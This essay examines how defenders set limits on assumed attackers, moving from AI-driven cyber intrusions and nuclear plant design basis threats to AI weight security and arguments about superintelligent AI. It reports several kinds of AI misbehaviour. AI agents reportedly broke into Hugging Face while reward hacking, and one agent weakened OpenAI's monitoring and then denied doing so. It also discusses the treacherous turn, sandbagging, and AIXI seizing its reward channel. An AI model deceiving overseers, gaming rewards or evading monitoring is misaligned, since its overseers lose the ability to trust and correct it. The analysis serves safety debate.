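A real attacker needs a model without safeguards, a way into the network, and a way to avoid the people guarding it, according to an AISI passage that Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

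The safeguards may not protect anyone for long. Diario TI reports that Haigh expects open-weight models to reach this level during 2027. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers, where its developer can't monitor its use or cut off access.

Detection should remain more effective, provided somebody acts on the alerts. A team that responded within an hour would have had time to interrupt even the fastest attack on Zero Energy. If nobody reads the alerts until Monday morning, a company could lose its network over the weekend. Haigh thinks these attacks would be detectable, but that the latest models could probably break into some British organisations by themselves.

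Real attackers were already using AI by then, in less impressive ways. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. These attacks exploited familiar weaknesses and did nothing ordinary attackers couldn't, but they were faster, more persistent and cheaper. The British prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled an attack that disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions in November, though investigators had not yet established how.

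### Whether defenders can search first

Searching for flaws takes less effort than it used to, so the assumption that somebody will find every flaw is now closer to the truth. Attackers still may not use every flaw they find, since an attacker with ten ways in may need only one. But it has become riskier to leave a flaw unfixed on the grounds that an expert would need several weeks to find it.

Defenders can use the same models, and they can often start earlier because they have the source code before release. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, the NCSC's Chichester says AI is finding flaws in government systems that would have taken people weeks or months to find.

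How much this helps depends on whether the defender and the attacker find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the defender finds and fixes 80. If the attacker's model would have found exactly those 80, the attacker now finds nothing. If it instead has an 80% chance of finding each flaw, regardless of what the defender found, it will find about 16 of the remaining 20. That is fewer than the 80 or so it would have found before the fixes, but it still leaves the attacker plenty of ways in.

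A fix also protects only the people who install it. Attackers can compare the old version of a program with the new one to see what changed, so publishing a fix can show them how to attack everyone who hasn't updated. This matters little for a browser that updates itself, but it is a serious problem for factory equipment that nobody can update.

Schneier expects the near future to be more dangerous because many systems can't be fixed or never are, and because finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing it. In the long run he expects defenders to gain the advantage because AI will check all software for flaws during development. He is more worried about systems of rules such as tax codes. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but a country may take years to close a tax loophole, and the people who profit from it will lobby to keep it open.

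His forecast is plausible for software that somebody maintains, but it offers little to the owner of an old system, who may never reach the long run. Haigh advises fixing flaws in exposed systems within hours and disconnecting old systems that nobody can update or monitor.

### Arguments that relied on skilled people being scarce

Some of the best reasons for ignoring unlikely attacks depended on attackers having to spend an expert's time on each victim. Under Herley's condition, an attack is profitable only if the average gain exceeds the cost of an attempt, and AI can lower that cost. Suppose a successful attack on a company earns $20,000. If an attempt takes a specialist a week and costs $4,000, one attempt in five must succeed for the criminal to break even. If GPT-6.2 Astra does the work for $168, the median cost of its runs, one in 119 is enough. The real cost would be higher than $168,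 since the criminal still has to get into the network and collect the money.

Based on the same figures, the change will probably reach companies before it reaches most individuals. Attacking a million people at $168 each would cost $168 million, and few people have accounts that would earn an attacker that much per attempt on average. This kind of attack is still far more expensive per person than spam, which costs almost nothing.

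| Reason for expecting an attack to be rare | What was scarce | Effect of cheap AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Most attacks need work on each victim (Herley) | Skilled time | Much weaker for companies, somewhat weaker for individuals |
| Users outnumber criminals by a thousand to one (Herley) | Criminals | Weaker, because one criminal can run many AI agents |
| Only an intelligence service can carry out the hardest attacks (Mickens) | Expertise | Weaker once capable models without safeguards are widely available |
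| Thieves have easier methods than breaking codes (Anderson, Stamos) | Partly expertise | Weaker where AI makes a difficult method easy |
| Stolen bank passwords are hard to turn into cash (Herley) | People willing to move stolen money | Mostly unchanged |
| A login page allows only so many guesses (Florêncio and colleagues) | Permitted attempts | Unchanged as long as the limit works |
| Nobody can try all 2¹²⁸ keys (Boneh and Shoup) | Computing power | Unchanged, unless AI finds a method better than trying keys |

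Stamos's remark that attackers do the simplest thing that works may well still be true. ITPro reports that 88% of the incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's latest annual report began in one of four familiar ways, including deceptive emails and the misuse of valid accounts. As long as these methods work, attackers have little reason to pay even $168 for a cleverer one. But a company that blocks all four can no longer assume, as it might have in 2025, that the next simplest attack requires an expert.

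## Official limits on the attacker where one failure could be catastrophic

Nuclear regulators describe an attacker with definite limits, not a perfect one, even though underestimating an attacker could kill people who live near a reactor. A company that makes this mistake usually survives to correct it. Officials who guard against catastrophe generally specify an attacker to defend against, justify that limit, decide who will deal with anything stronger, and revise the description as threats change. Critics suspect that officials often base the limit on how much money is available.

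### The attackers a nuclear plant must stop

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the attackers that plant operators must be able to stop from causing a dangerous release of radiation. It calls this description a design basis threat. *Purpose and scope* (10 CFR 73.1), available on the US government's eCFR site, describes a group whose members have military training, are willing to die and know which equipment to destroy. They carry explosives and automatic weapons with silencers, and they may attack in several groups through several entrances. An employee may help them by passing on information, disabling alarms or joining the fight. The attackers may also use a truck bomb, a bomb on a boat or a cyber attack.

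The public text omits the number of attackers, the size of the bombs and the exact weapons, which the NRC gives to operators in restricted documents. Keeping these details secret makes sense, since attackers who knew the number could bring more people. But the details don't meet one of Carlini's conditions for a good secret, because nobody could replace them quickly after a leak. When the NRC raised the threat that plants must defend against in April 2003, it gave them 18 months to put new defences in place.

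In *Design Basis Threat*, the notice explaining its 2007 revision of the rule, the NRC denies that the threat represents a "worst case". It argues that people can always imagine another attack, so it relies on tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for. This applies the first of the three views to a possible catastrophe.

In the NRC's mock attacks, the attacking team can study a plant's defences and choose its own plan, including whether to split up or concentrate its force at one point, but it may not exceed the set limits on attackers, weapons and explosives. Cryptographers similarly limit the attacker's computing power but not the attacker's method.

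The number of attackers comes from statistics on hundreds of terrorist attacks, including a few unusually large ones. Members of the public objected that it was smaller than 19, the number of hijackers on 11 September 2001. The NRC replied that one official report had counted four separate hijackings, although the FBI had counted one act by four coordinated teams. The statistics therefore depend partly on what counts as one attack.

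*Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, gives another of the NRC's reasons for limiting the number of attackers that plants must plan for. NRC staff thought a larger group would be more likely to attract attention before it could strike. Similar reasoning had supported a much lower limit. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the assumed threat in the 1990s was three attackers and an employee who supplied information but didn't fight. It had barely changed since the 1970s, when most people expected intelligence agencies to detect any larger conspiracy. Those agencies failed to stop the 19 hijackers on September 11, 2001. The argument may still hold for groups above some size, but the NRC needs evidence of how large a group must be before detection becomes likely.

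Most revisions have followed attacks on other targets. The NRC added truck bombs to the assumed threat after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and after a vehicle got into a nuclear plant. It made the assumed threat more severe again after September 2001. So far it has been able to learn from attacks elsewhere, but it can't count on attackers to try each new method on another target first.

### Attackers left to somebody else

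Under 10 CFR 50.13, a rule from 1967, operators need not protect a plant against an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". NRC officials told GAO that the commission had been thinking of a Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. CustomsMobile's *Attacks and destructive acts*, a copy of the newer rules for advanced reactors, contains the same exclusion. The exclusion is sensible for armies, since a company can't maintain its own military.

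Excluding airliners is harder to justify. GAO notes that the original plan for the September 2001 attacks considered nuclear plants as targets, yet the design basis threat still does not include an attack from the air. The NRC argues that stopping an aircraft would require military weapons such as anti-aircraft missiles. Someone would have to quickly identify a hostile plane and get permission to fire, and the missiles might harm people nearby. About 820 of the 919 public comments on the 2007 rule favoured a passive defence, such as a "beamhenge" of steel beams and cables around the reactor, but the NRC rejected this as unnecessary.

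The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divided the work of protecting nuclear plants from hijacked planes. Airport screeners, air marshals and the military are supposed to keep the planes away, while plant operators must limit the damage if one gets through. Since 2002, operators have had to plan for losing large parts of a plant to fire or explosion. The NRC's studies of a few plants found that an airliner crash was unlikely to both damage the reactor core and release enough radiation to affect public health.

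Assigning each part of the job to someone is much better than declaring an attack out of scope and forgetting it. It is less certain that everyone would do their part in time. GAO reports that the mock attacks did not directly test the police or other outside agencies, and that guards only simulated the call for help. In 2006 the NRC brought together the military, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security to rehearse an aircraft attack, but the rehearsal was a tabletop discussion.

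Drones have reopened the question of where to set these limits. The NRC acknowledges that plant guards have no authority to shoot one down, and it points to the strength of the buildings. In *NRC Decision Leaves U.S. Nuclear Plants Vulnerable to Terrorist Drones*, Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, replies that this ignores the variety of ways attackers could use drones. A strong building protects well against a small drone that crashes into it, but not against one that helps attackers on the ground, for example by showing them where the guards are.

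### Whether cost or intelligence set the limit

GAO found the NRC's process for choosing the 2003 threat generally logical. Specialists on the NRC's staff read intelligence reports and asked, for each weapon or tactic, who had used it, how often, and against what kind of target. In January 2003 they sent a draft to the nuclear industry and others. The same specialists then collected the industry's objections while still analysing the intelligence.

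The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, thought the truck bomb was too large. It said that such bombs were improbable and that some sites lacked the land to keep one far enough away. The staff reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed. The institute also objected to several weapons, and said that defending against one of them would cost $1 million to $7 million per site, plus up to $2 million a year. The staff removed a number of weapons, saying that terrorists had seldom used them.

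The five-member commission then removed two more weapons, against its staff's advice. Terrorists around the world had used one of them extensively since the 1970s. One commissioner considered the two weapons typical of an enemy of the United States. Another accepted that terrorists had become more likely to use them but questioned whether private guards could reasonably be expected to cope. A commissioner who wanted to keep one of the weapons told GAO that he thought defending against it was affordable.

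The first commissioner's argument stretches the 1967 exclusion too far. That rule excludes attackers based on who they are, and the armed forces are responsible for defending against a foreign army. Obtaining a more powerful weapon does not make a terrorist part of a foreign army, and it does not mean soldiers will be at the site to stop him.

The commissioners rejected some of the industry's requests. They kept the larger number of attackers and the violent insider, although the institute estimated that defending against such an insider would cost each site $5 million a year for staff alone. They then softened the insider requirement by accepting that background checks, drug tests and psychological evaluations make a violent insider less likely. The institute calculated that the industry spent over $1.2 billion on security after September 2001, or about $18 million for each of 65 sites.

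The NRC's limits are harder to defend when compared with the Department of Energy's. The department runs its own nuclear sites and used similar intelligence, but it assumed that attackers at sites where sabotage could release radiation might have weapons that the NRC left out. Its standard was even stricter for places that store nuclear weapons, which is easy to justify because a stolen bomb could do more harm. Greater harm doesn't explain the difference at the sites at risk of sabotage, which both agencies considered comparable to the ones the NRC regulates.

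NRC officials told GAO that the staff made the changes after further analysis and after considering what defences were reasonable, not simply because the industry wanted them. GAO concluded only that the process created the appearance of industry influence. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the influence inappropriate in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*. GAO's evidence shows that affordability affected some commissioners' views, but it doesn't establish why the staff changed their minds.

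GAO accepted that commissioners may consider what private guards can reasonably do, but objected that they had no written criteria for this. It also wanted other staff to deal with the industry. GAO later recorded that the NRC had made the second change, so that its specialists now give senior managers an initial assessment before anyone asks the industry about it. NRC officials resisted written criteria because these would limit the commissioners' discretion, but limiting discretion is the purpose of criteria. Without them, an outsider can't tell whether the commission dropped a weapon because attackers were unlikely to use it or because defending against it would be expensive, which doesn't make its use any less likely.

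### The same attackers and fewer guards

An operator can also save money by reducing the defence while the official attacker stays the same. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) proposed relaxing many security rules, following an order from President Trump to reduce unnecessary burdens and concentrate on credible risks. Plants would still have to protect themselves against the design basis threat, but with only "reasonable" rather than "high" assurance, and they would no longer need at least ten armed responders. With the commission's approval, a plant could rely entirely on the police or other outside forces.

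The NRC says the change of adjective alters nothing, because it decided in 2016 that the two phrases mean the same in practice. Its proposal would also let each operator work out how many guards its site needs, instead of setting a minimum of ten. A fixed minimum is crude, since a compact site may need fewer guards than a sprawling one, and replacing it with performance tests could be an improvement if the tests were demanding. But the same proposal would cut guards' tactical drills from four a year to two, and would require each guard to take part in a full mock attack only once every three years instead of annually. Separately, the NRC has given operators a larger part in developing the scenarios for its own mock attacks, although it must still approve them.

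A more attractive part of the proposal would exempt operators from most of the physical security rules if they showed that the design basis attackers could not cause a release above set radiation limits, even if no guard or operator intervened. This would remove the assumption that the guards win and reward engineers who design reactors to meet that standard from the start. Most existing plants couldn't qualify, because their builders gave little thought to security.

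The commission estimates that the whole package, which also covers drug tests and work hours, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how one discounts future savings. In UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Lyman says the proposal's "clear objective" is to save owners money. He argues that local police have other duties, may arrive late, and lack the training to fight terrorists. But he welcomes one part, which would strengthen protection against the theft of a type of uranium fuel that terrorists might use in a bomb. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the old rules reflected past threats and technologies.

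The NRC had already considered cost in a related decision in April 2026, when it set an expiry date for its requirement that designers of new reactors assess the effects of an aircraft impact. *NRC Moves to Again Sunset Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the commission believes other rules cover the danger adequately and the safety benefit doesn't justify the cost. The commission at least states this trade-off openly, so critics can dispute its calculations. The final version of the wider security rule is planned for 11 January 2027, according to a timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

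### Terrorists who change their plans

Officials can also go wrong by assigning fixed probabilities to attackers' choices. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of bioterrorism with an event tree, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome of each step in an attack. Engineers use such trees to study reactor accidents, where a valve fails at much the same rate whether or not anybody has prepared for the failure.

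The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, criticised this method in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). Its committee wanted the department to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe American defences and adjust their plans. For example, a terrorist who learns that a country has stockpiled a vaccine against one disease may use a different disease.

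In an invented example, attackers choose disease A 60% of the time and disease B 40% of the time. An attack with A causes 100 units of harm, and one with B causes 80. The government can afford either a vaccine that reduces A's harm to 10 units or faster detection that reduces the harm from each disease by 40%.

| Defence | Average harm if attackers keep to their habits | Harm if attackers always choose the worse disease |
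|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 100 |
| Vaccine against A | 38 | 80 |
| Faster detection of both | 55.2 | 60 |

The vaccine looks much better than faster detection if the attack probabilities are fixed. But attackers who respond to the vaccine would just switch to B, so faster detection is the better purchase against them.

*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), by Barry Ezell, Steven Bennett and colleagues, argued that event trees could still be useful alongside models of intelligent attackers, with experts supplying the probabilities of attack. The example partly supports this. The vaccine remains the better choice if fewer than about 41% of the attackers who prefer A would switch to B. In that case, an analyst who assumes perfect attackers would buy the wrong defence, while an expert who knows how hard it is to switch can account for that in the tree.

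In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox answered that the defender's probabilities may be a poor guide, because attackers act on what they themselves know. Attackers may also learn from the defender's assessment and strike where it rates an attack as unlikely. This is a strong objection to keeping the same probabilities after buying a defence. It is weaker when experts estimate how attackers will switch targets in response, though they will rarely have much evidence about this.

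### Who might steal an AI model

Companies that build advanced AI systems have to protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, describes five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger group of attackers than the one before.

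| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
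| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

These descriptions are much more informative than "state-of-the-art security" and, unlike the NRC's numbers, they are public. But they become outdated as attackers' tools improve. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in AISI's test, so $10,000 would pay for 59 attempts at that price. If criminals obtain such a model without safeguards, an attacker with a level 2 budget may be able to do work that RAND expected only from level 3.

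In May 2025 Anthropic's security policy for models that needed its third safety level, ASL-3, covered attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees, as well as government programmes that attack many targets with familiar methods. It excluded governments that single out Anthropic and a few private groups with comparable abilities, which the company left to a stricter standard for more dangerous models. A nuclear plant operator can rely on an existing air force to deal with attackers beyond its own limit, whereas Anthropic was relying on its own future security team. That is reasonable only if the stronger security is in place before the more dangerous models arrive.

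Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 based its security recommendations on RAND's levels. It recommended security in line with level 2 for a model that could significantly help someone make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Level 2 is a puzzling choice for the weapons risk, because RAND places well-funded terrorists at level 3, and they are among the people most likely to want such a model. Google acknowledged that stronger security can slow innovation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 mostly listed security practices, such as layered defences and strict limits on access, without drawing as clear a line between attackers, which leaves outsiders less to criticise but also less to check.

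Developers revise these documents often, and a later version may draw the line somewhere else.

### A model that anyone can download

Attackers don't need to steal a model's weights once a company has published them. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous somebody could make the models. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), assumes an attacker with expert knowledge, plenty of computing power, specialised data and training software as good as OpenAI's own.

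The researchers deliberately made the larger gpt-oss model more dangerous, but it was still less capable in biology and cybersecurity than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below the level that requires its stronger safeguards. The altered model was at most slightly more capable in biology than models other developers had published. These findings helped persuade OpenAI to release the weights.

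The test is demanding, since few criminals have anything like OpenAI's resources, but it still assumed an attacker limited to the methods of 2025. A nuclear operator can hire more guards when the NRC raises the threat it must defend against, but OpenAI can't act on a later revision because it can't recall models that people have already downloaded.

The comparison with other published models measures only what one release adds, so each small increase can look harmless even as the increases accumulate. If ten releases in a row each raised a dangerous ability by 5%, it would end up 63% above where it started. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's comparison with the level that requires stronger safeguards, doesn't rise with each release.

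### Telling a budget from a forecast

All of these limits depend on money to some extent, because RAND's levels are partly defined by what attackers can spend and defenders have budgets too. This is a serious problem when the cost of a defence changes what officials say attackers can do. A commission can state that terrorists have a weapon and that it has decided not to pay for protection against it, which lets others challenge the decision. It hides that decision if it instead writes that terrorists are unlikely to use the weapon when its own specialists think otherwise. Companies did something similar when they came to regard their internal networks as safe because a firewall was the only defence they could manage.

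The order of events gives some evidence of whether a limit was changed to suit the defender. The staff's earlier draft still existed, so GAO could see that the truck bomb had been reduced to the size the industry preferred. The clearest public example among AI developers is Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard on 14 May 2025. Eight days later, it announced that it was applying the standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. The timing is consistent with Anthropic having changed the standard to match its existing defences, but doesn't prove it, because a company preparing to apply a standard will also notice unclear or unrealistic wording. Anthropic did publish the exclusion, so its customers and critics knew which attackers it no longer claimed to stop.

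An auditor could settle more of these disputes by comparing the first assessment of the attackers with the final one and asking for the reason for each difference and its cost. GAO did this for the NRC with access to classified documents. The developers' early drafts are private, so outsiders usually have only the published version from which to judge whether a limit was based on evidence or budget.

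## How much power to grant the AI in a catastrophe scenario

RAND could describe the people who might steal an AI model by their budgets and skills because such people exist. Nobody has comparable records of a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at almost everything, so anyone who imagines one as the attacker has to decide how much power to give it. Many people give it as much as they like, and whether that is reasonable depends on what they are trying to show.

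### A standard for a design and a premise in a forecast

If developers find an AI design that does no harm at any level of power, they don't need to know whether the AI is powerful enough to escape from the computers it runs on. Some developers might instead argue that their AI is safe because it isn't powerful enough to escape, but that argument fails if it is. A design that is safe at any level of power removes the need for this assumption, just as hashing passwords means a programmer no longer relies on nobody reading the file.

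A forecast that an AI will escape and destroy humanity can be right only if the AI's power is above c. If the forecaster defends it by saying that a superintelligence could do anything, the forecast depends on that assumption and is only as good as his reasons for it.

Overestimating the AI also has different consequences for the developers and the forecaster. If the AI turns out to be feeble, the developers have done more work than necessary but their design is still safe, whereas the forecaster's prediction is false. Engineers similarly make a lift cable strong enough to hold several times the permitted load, even though they don't expect the lift to carry that much.

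### The omnipotence test

In the dialogue MIRI published, Yudkowsky argues that an AI that would hurt people if it gained "total cosmic powers" is already trying to hurt them, in some sense, and fails only because it lacks the ability. If it is looking for a way to do harm, its developers have made a mistake, even if they are confident it won't find one. He would rather they made sure the search never ran.

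In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), Yudkowsky asks designers to suppose that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome just by choosing it. If it would then do harm, he argues, they should treat that as a bug, however unlikely the AI is to gain such power. He compares this to NASA discovering that a rocket would explode if four planets lined up. Even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years, the engineers wouldn't be satisfied, because the fault shows that the code handles some general case wrongly.

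*AI safety mindset*, an Arbital article for AI safety researchers, gives an example of what the test can reveal. AIXI, a mathematical design for a general intelligence by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, tries to maximise a number it receives through a reward channel. Hutter imagined that its creators would train it by controlling this channel. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing the channel. While AIXI is weak, the best way to earn reward is to do what the programmers want, so it looks obedient. Once it is strong enough, it takes the channel. Its aim is the same throughout, so researchers who only watched the weak version would miss the problem, but they would see it at once if they imagined AIXI as omnipotent.

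The test also favours lists of permitted actions over lists of forbidden ones. If the AI becomes able to take a new action overnight, a list of forbidden actions won't cover it, but a list of permitted actions will rule it out until somebody adds it.

Yudkowsky wants developers to keep estimating the AI's real abilities. They might still put the computer in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case the AI starts trying to communicate in ways they haven't approved. But he treats the cage as a second line of defence.

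### Whether any system could pass

Perhaps no AI worth building would pass the omnipotence test by remaining safe if it had unlimited power. A useful AI must pursue some aim, and with unlimited power even a slightly wrong aim could be disastrous. Even a kind and sensible person might do terrible harm by mistake with that much power. The test may therefore look as useless as a test against an all-powerful attacker, which every defence fails.

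This test differs because the evaluator gives the power to the system being judged and considers what that system would do. A pocket calculator with unlimited power would go on adding numbers, while AIXI would take over its reward channel. The test can therefore distinguish some designs, but it is much less clear that it can distinguish any two designs that are capable enough to be useful.

Yudkowsky accepts that perhaps no AI could use unlimited power safely. He thinks an AI with that much power should still be able to notice that something strange has happened and suspend itself. This standard is easier to meet because the AI only has to stop. But an omnipotent AI that wanted to keep going would disable whatever was supposed to stop it, so the proposal works only if the AI doesn't want to avoid suspension. On Arbital, the first line of defence is likewise an AI that doesn't want to hurt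 anyone.

With current methods, developers can't simply decide to build an AI that doesn't want to hurt them. Yudkowsky asks why anyone would write a program that wanted to hurt them, instead of writing different code. That is a good question for a programmer who specifies the AI's aims line by line, but companies that train their models don't write the aims and can't reliably read them in the finished weights. One commenter on the Arbital article thought it sensible to assume that a system built to maximise something may do so very well, but far more speculative to assume that training may produce a malicious superintelligence whenever it achieves something impressive. Another replied that evolution selected for reproduction and produced humans, who want other things. Shlegeris's distinction between the training process and the trained model matters here too, because the reply shows that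 a model's aims can differ from what its training selected for. It doesn't show how often those aims are malicious.

A company that can't show its model would pass can try another argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses how developers could justify the claim that their AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One of its four categories of argument is that the systems are totally unable to cause one. This depends on an upper limit to the AI's power, which is the assumption Yudkowsky wants to remove. It is still a good argument for a weak, thoroughly tested model, but a developer has to make it again for every stronger model, and such judgements can go out of date quickly. For example, AI models broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in a year when AISI had expected none to succeed.

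Arbital concedes that fixing every exotic failure may be a poor use of effort for a word processor. The effort makes more sense for a space probe or the software that moves a reactor's control rods, since nobody can wait for those to fail before repairing them. A developer whose design fails the omnipotence test overall can still apply the test to one assumption at a time. For example, if the plan relies on a programmer reacting quickly, it may be easy to make the AI wait for approval instead.

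The Arbital article moves from a design standard to a forecast. Schneier distinguished ciphers that would stop your kid sister from ciphers that would stop major governments. The article adds a third kind of security, which would stop a superintelligence, and calls it "unobtainable". It also calls it extremely likely that any superhuman attacker able to show people information could manipulate them. That prediction needs evidence, but the case for a well-designed AI doesn't depend on it. A developer has good reason not to rely on containment that nobody can show would hold, even if nobody can show that it would fail.

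### When good behaviour proves nothing

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that good behaviour in a sealed test environment doesn't show that an AI is safe to release. A hostile AI might realise that its release depended on the test, and behave well until it was too strong to stop. He called this the "treacherous turn". Such an AI might also fail difficult tests on purpose to hide its abilities.

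John Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) compares Bostrom's reply to an argument about God. Many people think that a good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering. Sceptical theists answer that suffering which looks pointless may serve some purpose that humans can't understand. Their critics object that, by this reasoning, somebody who found an injured child tied to a tree would have no idea whether to help, since the child's suffering might be necessary for a greater good.

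Danaher thinks the treacherous turn may have similarly awkward results. If an AI can hide both its aims and its abilities, then IBM's Watson, a program that won a television quiz, might already be hiding its own and waiting to act. One could conclude that the idea is absurd and continue careful testing, or accept it, shut down all AI research and hope it isn't already too late. Danaher doesn't choose between these conclusions, but asks people on both sides to decide how remote a possibility has to be before they can ignore it.

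The choice is less stark if the value of a test depends on how well the AI can deceive. Suppose people initially think there is a 10% chance that an AI is hostile, and that a hostile AI has an independent 5% chance of giving itself away in each test. It would then have about a 0.6% chance of passing 100 tests in a row. If a friendly AI always passes, 100 passes reduce the chance of hostility from 10% to about 0.07%. But if a hostile AI never gives itself away, the chance stays at 10% however many tests the AI passes.

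A perfect deceiver therefore makes the tests worthless, but it doesn't make hostility any more likely than it was before. Treating an AI's friendliness as a sinister sign goes beyond Bostrom's argument. The calculation also answers Danaher's worry about Watson, because there was no independent reason to think a quiz program could plan such a deception.

Current systems are not perfect deceivers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face rarely discussed how to avoid being noticed by people, and investigators could read much of their reasoning. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, commenting on Aaronson's *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), doubted that AIs would pretend flawlessly until the right moment, since they don't do anything else flawlessly. But one of the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in October then denied it, so developers can't take honesty for granted.

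Scott Aaronson, also a computer scientist, was working on AI safety at OpenAI when he wrote that essay. He retells the case for fearing AI as a medieval peasant might hear it. In this version, an alien may soon be much cleverer than us, and even if it has always been friendly, "it could just be biding its time before it strikes". The argument reminds him of school bullies and tyrants who persecuted clever people, though he admits that his response is emotional.

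His version shows why the argument frustrates so many people. "It would outsmart you" is a fully general counterargument, meaning that one can use it against any safety measure. Somebody who proposes guards will hear that the AI would fool them, or, if they propose a second AI to watch the first, that the two would conspire. Because the same objection applies to every measure, it can't help anyone tell a good one from a bad one.

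A general argument can still be correct. If a beginner proposed ten plans for beating a chess grandmaster, someone could answer each time that the grandmaster would have a reply, and would probably be right. We believe this because the grandmaster's results show how good she is at chess. A forecaster who gives the same answer about a superintelligence still has to show how strong it would be in the contest that matters. A designer can find the answer useful without settling that question, by trying to build an AI that wouldn't want to outsmart its guards.

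Aaronson also doubts that the AI would have a motive to cause a catastrophe. He thinks it possible, but far from trivial, that a mind could master human moral philosophy and never question an aim such as making as many paperclips as possible. Giving the imagined AI more power doesn't answer this objection, because power doesn't determine its goals. Aaronson gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction.

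### What weaker systems can show

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares for not using evidence from existing AI systems to support the claims about superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three critics, who work at the AI company Mechanize, say that a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence is unfalsifiable in practice. Herley made the same complaint about warnings that a password is insecure.

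They are especially critical of the suggestion that today's friendly chatbots may have very different aims underneath. They argue that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to work might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in advance that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence, because its makers trained it repeatedly until it sounded friendly. The distinction is fair, since we trust the colleague partly because we have known many other people who baked, and suspicion would be reasonable only if a few of them had been poisoners. Still, the weakness of this evidence doesn't give us a reason to think the chatbot is hostile.

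Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains very little of the information in a brain, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a model directly. They conclude that developers largely get what they train for. But that may differ from what developers want. For example, training rewarded OpenAI's models for probing the limits of their tools, although nobody at OpenAI wanted them to break into another company.

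Barnett and colleagues disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares most importantly about whether people will be able to learn from mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers must get alignment right before an AI becomes strong enough to kill everyone, because there will be no second attempt afterwards. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is a wide range between a powerless system and one that could take over the world. They place Microsoft in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't conquer the planet. They argue that AI systems will pass through this range, and that people will see problems and correct them, as they did with cars and planes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligences to dragons that will roast their owners when fully grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody can learn how they behave.

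The critics are right that intermediate systems provide evidence, and anyone who predicts disaster should say what they expect to see in them. Their comparison with cars works only if the intermediate failures are visible and resemble the later ones, and if companies act on them. The Hugging Face incident, eight months after their essay, was visible. It also fits their view of the likely dangers quite well. They had named "reward hacking", in which an AI finds an unintended way to score well, as a plausible risk, and most of the agents were trying to find out how the test was scored. But the incident is some evidence against their claim that repeated correction had made OpenAI's models dramatically more controllable, because the models involved were much more advanced.

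### Games that intelligence cannot win

How far intelligence alone can get an attacker is a separate question. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel grants that somebody might build an AI a hundred times smarter than a human at everything humans do, but he thinks he could still beat it at chess if it had only a king and pawns. By the usual count (one point for a pawn, nine for a queen), it would start with 8 points to his 39.

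Hoel expects smaller handicaps to be enough in more complicated games. In StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies, he thinks a 30-second head start would let excellent human players beat an AI consistently. Thinking a hundred times faster doesn't speed up the AI's factories or soldiers. Hoel also describes a game called Conquer the World, in which one agent with few resources has to defeat all of humanity without dying. He believes no strategy can win it consistently.

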